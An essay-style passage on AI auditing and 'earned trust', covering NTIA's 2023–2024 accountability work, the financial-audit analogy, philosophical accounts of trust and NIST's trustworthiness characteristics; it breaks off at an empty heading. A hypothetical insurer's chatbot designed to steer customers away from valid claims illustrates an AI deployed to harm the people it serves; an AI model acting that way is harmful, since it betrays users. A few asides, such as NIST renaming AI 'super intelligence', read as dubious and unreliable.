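# Whether algorithmic audits can verify that an AI system is trustworthy

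## What an AI audit is, and the argument that it can earn trust

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated claims or criteria, ending in a reported finding. The name and much of the logic come from financial auditing. Audits cover systems ranging from software that ranks job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Since 2023, US policy documents have presented audits as a source of "earned trust" in such systems, meaning trust based on evidence that people other than the developer can check. Whether audits can provide such trust is disputed, partly because people use the same few terms to mean different things.

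### The vocabulary

Much of the official US vocabulary comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), an appendix to its report on AI accountability, defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a large language model and a simple statistical formula that scores loan applications. A model is the component of a system that computes outputs from inputs.

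Suppose a software company (the developer) trains a model to score job applicants, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) buys it to shortlist cashiers. Either company can cause problems without the other knowing. The developer may have trained the model on a customer's data without being able to tell how the customer collected it. The supermarket may start using the scores to pick managers, which the developer never intended. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) describes both problems, so an auditor has to decide whose data and whose decisions to examine.

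Evaluation is a general term for tests and reviews. In red-teaming, testers use an attacker's methods to look for flaws, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot give harmful advice. An impact assessment is an organisation's own study of whom a system might harm and what to do about it. Certification is a formal statement that a system or an organisation meets specified requirements, and it often follows an audit. The assurance that outsiders receive from this work consists of evidence and a reasoned opinion that the system meets stated claims or criteria. The NTIA glossary describes assurance as "justified confidence", a phrase from international software standards.

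Writers on AI auditing use "assessment" and "audit" inconsistently. In its 2023 request for comment, NTIA observed that "assessment" often means a company's internal review and "audit" an outside review against accepted benchmarks at one point in time, but it acknowledged that insiders or outsiders may do either.

Labels for the auditor's position are more useful. In a first-party audit, the developer checks itself, as when the software company's own test team examines the hiring tool. In a second-party audit, the examiner is a customer or contractor with a stake in the result, such as the supermarket checking the tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an outsider with no stake, such as a university laboratory with no money in the matter. The 2024 glossary lists all three but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos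 (2026) instead calls a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise, and says the worth of any other internal audit depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has. Under the wider usage, which includes first-party audits, the reader can at least see from the label who did the checking.

A company that audits its own AI system can see everything, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) concedes that internal methods are currently more mature than external ones. The software trade group BSA warned the agency that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would make them look less hard for faults. But people who grade themselves tend to be forgiving, and the engineers' association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software "is a clear conflict of interest". A self-assessment can therefore find problems well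 without persuading anyone else that there are none. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) suggests that outsiders could make a company's internal assessments a main object of their scrutiny.

The developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) give more weight to internal safety processes than to outside assessment. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that third-party assessments may help confirm safety claims and add independence, but holds that they complement internal processes and cannot replace them. Its guidance distinguishes these assessments from "broader AI auditing practices", which it does not cover.

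### How "earned trust" entered US policy

NTIA opened its inquiry, "Earned Trust through AI System Assurance", on April 11, 2023. Alan Davidson, then the agency's head, launched it in Pittsburgh and asked which policies could support audits, assessments and certifications that would "create earned trust in AI systems" (Davidson, 2023, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*). The problem, he said, was that AI systems are often opaque, so outsiders struggle to know whether they perform as claimed.

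In the request, NTIA asked the public 34 questions. Some were sceptical, such as which goals of trustworthy AI might not be suited to standards at all, and how supposed accountability measures might "mask or minimize AI risks". NTIA received over 1,440 comments, and an employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals. Of the roughly 175 from institutions, about 48% came from industry, 37% from advocacy non-profits, and 15% from academic and other research organisations.

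The agency published its report on March 27, 2024. According to the introduction, NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), assurance should allow government agencies and others to assess whether claims about a system have been substantiated "and/or" whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthy AI. For these criteria, NTIA relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, whose list includes reliability, safety, privacy and fairness.

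That "and/or" joins two kinds of audit. The first, claim validation, checks whether a system does what its maker says it does. Suppose the developer of the hiring tool claims that it scores an application in under two seconds and gives the same score when only the applicant's first name changes. An auditor can confirm both claims without learning whether high scorers make good cashiers, or whether the tool marks down people with disabilities. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) gives two reasons to favor claim validation. It lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and consumer protection law already punishes companies that make false claims. The second kind of audit judges the system by criteria that its maker did not choose. It may be narrow, covering only the system's accuracy or whether it discriminates unlawfully, or it may include the company's data, governance and management of every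 identified risk.

The executive summary of NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) also describes accountability as a chain, which begins with documentation, disclosures, and access to the system. This information supports independent evaluations, including audits and red-teaming, which feed into consequences that may come from regulators, courts or the market. In the hiring example, the developer hands over test records and lets an auditor run the tool. The auditor reports that it rejects older applicants at an unusual rate. A regulator then opens a case, a rejected applicant sues, or the supermarket cancels the contract. If none of this happens, the audit has produced little more than a document. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in its comment to NTIA that assessments "are themselves not a form of accountability". More than three years later, Diakopoulos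 took the same view of audits, saying that they produce information that other people must understand and act on.

The agency made eight recommendations, among them that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. According to Roll Call, in *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), Davidson went further and said that government ought to require independent audits of the highest-risk systems. In the full text, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, principal author Goodman (2024) found strong arguments for mandatory audits of high-risk systems but doubted that government could yet require them for all such systems, because the ecosystem for AI audits "is still immature". Goodman also expected requirements to speed the ecosystem's growth. That is plausible, since few firms will train auditors for a service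 that nobody has to buy, but the first compulsory audits would then come from a profession still working out its methods. NTIA could not impose any of this itself, and within a year a new administration had revoked the executive order on AI to which several of the recommendations were tied.

### The model: a financial audit

Davidson introduced the idea by comparing it to financial audits, which create trust in the accuracy of financial statements, and said similar mechanisms could help assure that an AI system is trustworthy. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) explains how financial audits work.

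A company's managers prepare and certify its annual accounts, along with claims about the internal controls meant to keep the figures accurate. An independent certified accountant then tests the accounts and claims against rules that the company did not write. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, issues the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, recognises them as "generally accepted". Investors, who never see the company's ledgers, rely on the auditor's opinion when they decide whether to buy its shares.

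Auditors also need oversight, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms, under the SEC's supervision. NTIA judges the whole structure "relatively effective" but acknowledges that it has critics. Commenters wanted to copy several of its parts for AI, including an oversight board that would train AI auditors and rule on their conflicts of interest, and a requirement that public companies assess their controls over AI risk each year and have an auditor attest to the assessment. The accounting firm PwC, which sells audits, proposed the closest copy, in which management asserts that it complies with a standard for trustworthy AI and a third party gives assurance on that assertion.

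The analogy weakens in two places, and one is the rules. An accountant can look up how to record a lease, but an AI auditor who wants to know how much bias is too much will often find no agreed answer. NTIA admitted in its original request that experts might struggle to agree on standards for some of the qualities it wanted, or might never agree. Until standards arrive, the agency expects evaluators to earn trust through their own criteria and methods. A reader who could not judge the system must then judge those criteria and methods, which may be no easier.

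The other is time. Annual accounts mostly describe a year that is over. They contain some forecasts, such as how much of their debts to the company customers will pay, but last year's sales don't change after the audit. Someone who relies on an AI audit cares chiefly about what the system will do next, with inputs the auditor never tried. In a passage quoted in the 2023 request, NIST warns that the data behind AI systems can change "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", altering how the systems behave in ways that are hard to understand.

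### The argument in five premises

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable models, argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust. Many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries. The paper therefore concludes that somebody independent must examine the private evidence on everyone else's behalf.

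NTIA never set out its own reasoning as a formal argument, but its documents lean on each of the following steps:

1. It is possible to turn trustworthiness into criteria.
2. An auditor can obtain the evidence that bears on those criteria.
3. That evidence supports conclusions about untested and future behaviour.
4. The auditor is competent and reports honestly.
5. People can read the result correctly, and failure has consequences.

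Therefore, a clean audit gives good reason to trust the system.

The first premise assumes more than it seems to. Philosophers disagree about what trust is and whether software can deserve it, and even on a practical view the criteria need thresholds. NTIA's list of questions that an audit should answer, on matters such as training data, internal controls and documentation, uses "adequate", "sufficient" and their adverbs about a dozen times. Somebody has to decide what is adequate before an auditor can report that a system passed.

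On the second, an auditor of the hiring tool who can only submit invented applications and read the scores will learn less than one who can also see the training data and the developer's internal test results. The third is the step from the sample to cases the auditor did not test. A thousand test applications in March may reveal a good deal about how the tool would score the next one, but less about how it will score applicants the following year, when the supermarket has opened stores in another state and the developer has updated the model. NTIA wanted some high-risk systems evaluated both before release and on a continuing basis, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

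The fourth premise concerns auditors' incentives. An auditing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract may prefer not to find many problems. Liability is one remedy. ForHumanity, an auditing non-profit, expected that AI auditors might be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, so it advised NTIA to keep audits as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. The fifth premise repeats the last link of NTIA's chain and adds that readers must understand what the audit covered. Someone who sees the word "passed" without knowing what the auditor tested may trust the system for the wrong things.

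The argument needs all five premises to hold. Excellent access doesn't make a dishonest auditor's report reliable, and an honest auditor with the wrong criteria certifies the wrong thing. As an illustration, if each premise has a 90% chance of holding in a particular case and the five are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In practice the premises are likely to hold or fail together, which raises the joint chance, since a developer willing to hire a demanding auditor is probably also willing to open its files. If a premise fails, the audit gives no good reason to think the system is trustworthy, though the system may still be.

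The argument's conclusion has a strong and a weak reading, and the strong one needs more support from the premises. An audit either verifies that a system is trustworthy or, on the weak reading, gives evidence for specific claims about the system and leaves readers to decide what to make of them. NTIA's documents support both readings. The 2023 request referred to audits and other tools "proving that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy", which is the strong reading. The 2024 NTIA glossary is looser, since it allows an audit to "merely" verify claims or to measure a system against the attributes of trustworthy AI, whatever its maker has claimed. The analogy with finance is closer to the weak reading than people who use it tend to notice. A clean opinion on a company's accounts means that the accounts fairly follow the rules. It doesn't establish that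 the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying, and many companies with accurate accounts have gone bankrupt.

The weak reading needs only a much weaker first premise, because a claim about one measurable property needs no general theory of trustworthiness. The third premise can be weaker too if the claim is about how a particular version performed on a particular test. The fourth and fifth are still needed in full, and the fifth is arguably harder to satisfy, since the reader has to work out what a narrow finding leaves open. Some auditors prefer the weak reading. The security firm Trail of Bits told NTIA that audits should test systems against verifiable claims and not against accepted benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for both verification of developers' safety and security claims and evaluation against relevant standards, whereas NTIA joined the two with "and/or".

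An audit that verifies a claim is only as informative as the claim, which the developer usually writes. If an outside auditor confirms the software company's two-second scoring time, the company can accurately advertise its hiring tool as "independently audited", but the supermarket still doesn't know whether the tool picks good cashiers. Critics call this audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look better than it is. NTIA warned in 2023 that audits with too narrow a scope could create a "false sense" of assurance.

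## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A supermarket that buys an "independently audited" hiring tool may come to trust it, the tool may be reliable, and the supermarket may have good reason to trust it. People cite audits in support of all three claims, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Polls can measure whether people trust something. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), mentions a British poll from 2007 in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Such answers record attitudes, which people can hold regardless of the evidence. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused a vaccine that was far safer than measles. O'Neill concludes that audits should influence trust only by revealing who is trustworthy,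 and that an audit that led people to trust the untrustworthy would not be worth having.

A hiring tool's reliability depends on its performance, such as how often its high scorers turn out to be good cashiers. Justification for trusting it depends on the reasons a particular person has. The developer's engineers may have excellent reasons to trust the tool while a job applicant has none.

### Good will and commitment

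Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance, following Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's good will, which leaves the truster open to harm if that good will ends. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on any concern for them. People can also still rely on someone they no longer trust. After someone poisons food at the local shop, customers with no alternative may keep buying there and rely on the security guards to scare off poisoners.

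Baier adds that trusting someone with something means giving them some discretion over it, and that good will doesn't excuse going beyond that discretion. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because they think it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way. A developer arguably does too if it changes how its hiring tool ranks people without telling the supermarket, even if it sincerely believes the new ranking is better.

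The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that in Katherine Hawley's later account, trust depends on a commitment, whatever the motive behind it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and someone else gets used to eating the leftovers. If the colleague finishes everything one day, the other person may go hungry but has no complaint, because the colleague never promised leftovers and so gave the other person nothing to trust.

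An auditor has few ways to examine good will, because it is a state of mind. But companies write down many of their commitments in contracts and published policies, and an auditor can compare those with what the companies did.

### Can people trust software?

On either account, software looks like the wrong kind of thing to trust. Hawley writes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* that campers rely on a tent to keep them dry, but if it leaks, it makes sense to resent whoever promised to mend it rather than the tent. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) develops this point into an argument against the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines included the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust.

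Ryan finds five elements in ordinary trust. The truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. All three can be true of a supermarket that uses a hiring tool. The fourth element is the possibility of betrayal, and the fifth is a motive, either good will toward the truster or a sense of what one owes them. Ryan argues that AI systems lack both, since they feel nothing for the people who depend on them and cannot bear responsibility for what they do. Without these elements, people can only predict what a system will do from its past behaviour, which is reliance. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they may rely on him even though he isn't trustworthy.

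Ryan also has the practical worry that once people call a self-driving car trustworthy, its manufacturer can more easily blame the car for a crash. The argument covers only systems built for specific tasks. Today's general-purpose models seem more capable of making a commitment because they can write "I promise" on request, but writing those words isn't enough to make one.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue instead that an AI system itself can be trustworthy. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that an artificial system gets its obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. Good will can add to trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. This account would let an auditor examine the system alone, but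 it leaves open whose purposes should count. For example, if an insurer designs a chatbot to talk customers out of valid claims, the chatbot fulfils its designed function when it succeeds.

Another reply is that the trust is directed at people. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, which concerns a decision-support tool for childbirth, treats talk of trustworthy technology as an indirect way of referring to the people and processes behind it. Ryan allows for this kind of trust. An online bidder, for example, relies on eBay's website and trusts the company to deal with fraud.

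It is less clear whether a company is a much better object of trust than a tent. Hawley reports that Baier thought her own account could not easily cover organisations, and argues that people would lose little by giving up the distinction between trust and reliance for groups, since calling a company reliable or unreliable would serve most of the same purposes. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) answers that groups can have commitments and that people can trust groups to keep them. The dispute matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher, because a company's record of keeping its commitments is evidence on both views.

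Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat all trust in AI as "contractual", meaning a belief that the system will behave in a particular way in a particular context. They insist that the contract be explicit, because "trusting the model" can mean many things. In one of their examples, a model makes yes-or-no predictions and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Suppose it is right about 80% of applicants from one region and 20% from another, with equal numbers from each. A user who knows this can tell when to believe the model, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model's correctness really means trusting that one can tell its correct answers from its mistakes. An auditor who published only the overall accuracy would leave out the accuracy for each region, which is what the user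 most needs to know.

Jacovi and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and they call trust in it warranted if its trustworthiness causes that trust. One can test this by imagining a change that makes the system worse at keeping the contract. If the user's trust would stay the same, it is unwarranted, even if the actual system is trustworthy. If a supermarket trusts its hiring tool because of a certificate, that trust is therefore warranted only if a worse tool would have been unlikely to get the certificate.

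By Ryan's definitions, all this is reliance rather than trust. But Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. That brings their account close to Hawley's, with the developer as the party that made the commitment.

### People who cannot check for themselves

*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) argues that people place trust well when they can ask questions, trace a claim to its source and see whether it holds up. Most people cannot do this with a hiring model, and more documents may not help. O'Neill's later speech gives the example of patients who sign hospital consent forms they cannot follow. The doctors are probably trustworthy, but the form gives the patient no usable evidence of that. In O'Neill's view, an audit should both give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can assess,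 and an audit that does the first may not do the second.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, doubt that the public could ever assess individual AI systems. People often don't know that they are dealing with one, the number of systems keeps growing, and opting out is seldom possible. A cashier rejected by a hiring tool didn't choose the tool and may never learn its name. On this theory, the public can trust or distrust only the whole arrangement of rules, experts and enforcement around AI. Similarly, a patient doesn't ask someone in a white coat for proof of qualifications, because the coat represents a system that the patient assumes keeps impostors out.

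"Sanction" in the title of Knowles and Richards's paper can mean approval or punishment, and their model includes both. In the model, expert auditors read detailed documentation of each system and decide whether it is acceptable, working under an authority that can act against systems that aren't. Officials and companies also have to show the public that this is happening, for instance by announcing that a harmful system has been withdrawn. Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining an AI system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people need to understand the system to be safe.

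This seems to conflict with O'Neill's demand for evidence that non-experts can assess. The conflict is smaller if the evidence is about the authority. A job applicant can't evaluate a bias test, but can see whether the regulator has ever ordered a company to stop using a tool. The model is theoretical and draws on sociology, not on data about what changes public trust. One weakness is that an authority can look active without being effective, and the public's trust in it would then be as misplaced as trust in the tool.

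On Baier's account, a developer that behaves well only because it fears a fine is in the same position as the sexist employer. Baier proposes that a trust relationship is morally sound only if it doesn't depend on threats or on one side hiding its breaches of trust from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. On a strict reading, then, auditing replaces trust with reliance. But Baier makes exceptions, and accepts that fear has a proper role in people's trust that strangers won't openly commit crimes. O'Neill adds that no check is complete and that every check rests on trust in whoever performs it. With an audit, the public has to take less on trust from the developer, but it has to trust the auditor.

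*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) calls for a system in which developers "can earn trust - if they are trustworthy". It proposes seven mechanisms, including red-teaming, audit trails, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and sharing reports of accidents. Another is third-party auditing, in which the auditor either confirms the company's claims about confidential material or releases that material in aggregated form. The paper argues that such auditing can support trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

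A numerical example illustrates the "if" in their phrase. Suppose half of all developers are trustworthy. If 90% of those would pass an audit and only 30% of the rest would, then a pass raises the probability that a developer is trustworthy from 50% to 75%. If 90% of both groups would pass, the probability stays at 50%, no matter how long the audit report is. Avin and colleagues concede that their mechanisms mostly do not address motives, although they regard motives and integrity as part of what makes people, as distinct from machines, worthy of trust.

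NTIA, whose inquiry made "earned trust" a policy term, goes furthest in tying trustworthiness to checking. Its *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) states that trust is not a product that companies generate, and that trustworthiness "involves a dynamic between parties". It depends "in part" on how well the people who use or are affected by a system can question it and reach their own conclusions, directly or through proxies. This definition gives affected people, such as rejected job applicants, a place in the assessment, but it also means that two identical hiring tools could differ in trustworthiness merely because only one company answers questions. O'Neill would say that the tools are equally trustworthy and that people have better evidence about one of them. NTIA's "in part" allows a compromise in which willingness to answer questions helps make a company trustworthy, while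 reliability remains a separate matter.

### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, raised the best-known objection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that it spread largely because it offered comfort, with little evidence that it worked. Auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. Organisations then either created separate paperwork to satisfy the auditors or reshaped their work to make it easy to audit. When an audit missed a scandal, the usual response was to demand more auditing, so failures rarely counted against the practice.

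In an AI version, an auditor might visit a hiring software company, confirm that it has a fairness policy, check that a committee signed the minutes, and never run the tool. O'Neill, who takes up Power's phrase "audit explosion", describes the second kind of damage. Hospitals could shorten waiting lists by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones, and schools could raise results by choosing easier exams. O'Neill also points out that reported public trust fell in the same years that auditing grew. This is weak evidence that auditing caused the fall, because other things changed too, and O'Neill argues in her lectures that people's answers to pollsters are a poor guide to whom they trust.

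O'Neill's remedy is "intelligent accountability", in which people with enough time and experience to understand the work judge it and report on it, relying less on standard indicators. In the later speech, O'Neill observes that hardly anyone wants to abolish financial audits rather than reform them. Intelligent accountability answers part of Power's objection, since an auditor who runs the tool on awkward cases and is free to report failures isn't performing a ritual.

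Much of the complaint about audits in schools and hospitals is that they damaged working relationships, such as those between teachers and parents. This complaint applies less to AI hiring software, because a rejected applicant never had a relationship with the company that wrote it. Without an audit, the applicant has only the company's word. This doesn't refute Power, because an empty audit could still make things worse by discouraging people from asking questions.

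### Four cases

A supermarket might have used a reliable but unaudited hiring tool for three years and found that the cashiers it recommended stayed longer than those hired before. The supermarket then has reason to think the tool is reliable, provided it would notice if the results got worse. Rejected applicants have no such evidence, because they don't see the records and the records cover only people who were hired. The lack of an audit doesn't make the tool untrustworthy, but it leaves these applicants unable to justify trusting it.

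In the reverse case, the tool has passed an audit but performs badly. If the auditor was careless, the certificate never supported trust, but if the auditor was careful and unlucky, the supermarket's trust was reasonable but misplaced. The accounts disagree about the second case. For Jacovi and colleagues, the trust cannot be warranted, because the tool had no trustworthiness to cause it. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* takes a "reliabilistic" approach to such beliefs. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. A reliabilist can therefore say that the supermarket was justified but wrong, as long as audits of that kind are usually right. Anyone who defends audits needs some idea of how often they are right.

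The insurer's chatbot is a harder case. It answers quickly and quotes the policy accurately, but it also reliably steers customers away from valid claims. The insurer can rely on it completely. If the insurer told customers that the chatbot would help them claim, it has broken a commitment, and on Hawley's account they can fairly say that the insurer betrayed them. If the insurer promised nothing, Baier's account still explains what is wrong, because the insurer is exploiting customers' assumption of good will. The chatbot would pass an audit that checked only speed and accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues similarly point out that, with credit scores, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal. An auditor therefore has to decide whose risk to examine.

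In the last case, a developer has strong evidence that its model won't help anyone build a weapon, but publishing the tests would reveal how to build one. The model is safe and the developer's staff are justified in trusting it, but the public isn't, because it has only an announcement to go on. By NTIA's definition, the secrecy makes the model somewhat less trustworthy. That seems wrong as a description of the model, which is safe, but fair as a description of the public's position. O'Neill argues that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does, and Baier allows that people can properly trust intelligence officers without knowing what the officers know. An outside auditor who can read the secret tests is most useful in this case, whereas in the first case the supermarket would learn little from an audit.

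### What each account would require an audit to show

If Ryan is right that people can rely on software but not trust it, an audit of the hiring tool has to show how well it performs in the conditions where people will use it. Any claim about trust would need separate evidence about the company. On Kelp and Simion's account, an audit would need to establish what the tool is for and whether it is disposed to do that.

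Baier's account requires more than most auditors could deliver. They would have to show that those in charge care about the people the tool affects, and that their good behaviour doesn't depend on fines or concealment. An auditor could look for indirect signs, such as whether managers delayed a release after bad test results. Hawley's account requires a definite commitment, and evidence that the company can keep it and has kept similar ones. For Jacovi and colleagues, the audit would have to state the contract and its context, show that the system can fulfil the contract, and be strict enough that a worse system would have received a worse report.

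O'Neill holds that an expert finding isn't enough unless people outside the field can use it to decide whom to trust. Avin and colleagues require an audit that untrustworthy developers tend to fail, with some penalty when they do. Knowles and Richards would look beyond any single audit to whether an authority publicly acts on bad findings. NTIA's view is that the audit should show that a rejected applicant or her advocate can ask why the tool scored her as it did and get an answer she can use.

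## What an auditor checks a system against

An auditor needs something to compare a system with before reporting that it passed. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) lists four candidates: a claim by the developer, an independent standard, the terms of a contract, and ethical or scientific terms set by researchers. The first premise of the argument for earned trust, that trustworthiness can be turned into criteria, is easiest to defend for claims and contracts because they are already written down. With independent standards and researchers' terms, somebody still has to decide what is good enough.

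### Accurate claims about a bad tool

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The company's own claim served as the standard, so nobody had to decide how accurate such a detector should be.

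But a company can also choose claims that its product will meet. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that helped US health systems pick patients for extra care. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of those predictions could have passed the program.

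The health systems, however, used the score to find patients who needed the most help, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The tool failed the criterion that equally ill people should have equal priority. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that fixing the problem would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An advertising regulator would have had little to act on unless the developer had also implied that the score measured need.

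According to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system. The agency would ideally want audits of broader qualities to use replicable, standardised and transparent methods. Data & Society accepts that developers will always assess their own systems, but asks whether they alone should choose the metrics.

### The seven characteristics

US policy has relied mostly on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for criteria that the developer did not choose. This voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems, some of which are much easier to measure than others.

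| Characteristic | State of measurement | What an auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accepted for narrow tasks, contested for general-purpose models | Error rates on cases with known answers |
| Safe | Contested | Rates of harm, or how much a model helps someone attempting harm |
| Secure and resilient | Contested | The share of known attacks that succeed |
| Accountable and transparent | No accepted measure | Whether records exist and name someone responsible |
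| Explainable and interpretable | Contested | Scores for explanations, which vary with the method |
| Privacy-enhanced | Accepted for one kind of protection | A limit on how much one person's data can affect the output |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Several measures, which can conflict | Differences between groups in selection or error rates |

Measures of accuracy have the longest record. NIST has tested commercial facial recognition since 2002, and NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) credits these tests with revealing differences in accuracy by race and gender. They work because two photographs either show the same person or don't. NIST is now testing AI models more widely. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST would grade the models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train a model on the test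 questions. But many requests to a chatbot, such as asking for advice about a difficult colleague, have no single right answer to grade against.

For frontier models, an important measure of safety is uplift. Researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with a model's help and without it. The practices for doing this are unsettled, and NIST only began seeking comments on a draft in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses in place of AI.)

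An auditor can test a system's security by running known attacks and counting how many succeed, but the count leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so a pass describes the system only on the day of the test. NIST (2026) is still taking comments, until December 18, on draft terms for attacks on AI systems. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating.

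Privacy has the most exact measure, called differential privacy. A developer adds random noise to limit how much a system's output depends on any one person's data. Adding or removing that person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε (epsilon) is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. The measure doesn't determine which value of ε is private enough, or whether the company had permission to collect the data.

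Explanations are harder to check because there is often no known correct explanation to compare them with. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular explanation methods often disagree about which factors drove a model's decision. One method might attribute an applicant's low score mainly to a gap in employment, and another to the applicant's postcode. As for accountability, an auditor can confirm that a named manager signed off on a release, but there is no accepted scale for measuring how accountable that makes the company.

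In *AI Risk Management*, a discussion with a law firm, NIST's Elham Tabassi similarly contrasted traditional measures of accuracy, robustness and reliability with privacy, interpretability, safety and bias, which involve human judgement. NIST also warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Averaging the seven scores would therefore be misleading, since great accuracy doesn't make up for leaking medical records.

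The list may change. NIST is revising the framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. Anyone who reads that a system "meets the NIST framework" needs to know which version the auditor used and how the auditor interpreted "meets".

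### Measuring without a limit

Suppose an auditor finds that the hiring tool rejects 12% of applicants who would have made good cashiers. To turn this into a pass or a fail, the auditor needs a limit, such as 5% or 15%. NIST's framework doesn't supply one. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives.

NIST has good reasons for not setting fixed limits. An error rate that is tolerable when first shortlisting applicants for a cashier job could be disastrous in a cancer test, and a limit written for this year's models might be far too lax for next year's. NTIA accepts that standards without fixed limits last longer as technology changes, but warns that governments, the public and businesses using the technology cannot infer from compliance with them that "risks have been acceptably managed".

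If the developer supplies the missing limit, the audit becomes claim validation again. The auditor can confirm that the hiring tool stayed under the company's limit of 15%, but the company may have picked 15% after seeing the 12% result. NTIA therefore wants law or regulation to set the norms. It says technical standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values and may not be equipped to. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, gave NTIA the example of a standard for bias audits. Such a standard might have to state how much a system's performance may vary by race or gender before it counts as biased, and testing cannot determine that limit.

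### When measures of fairness conflict

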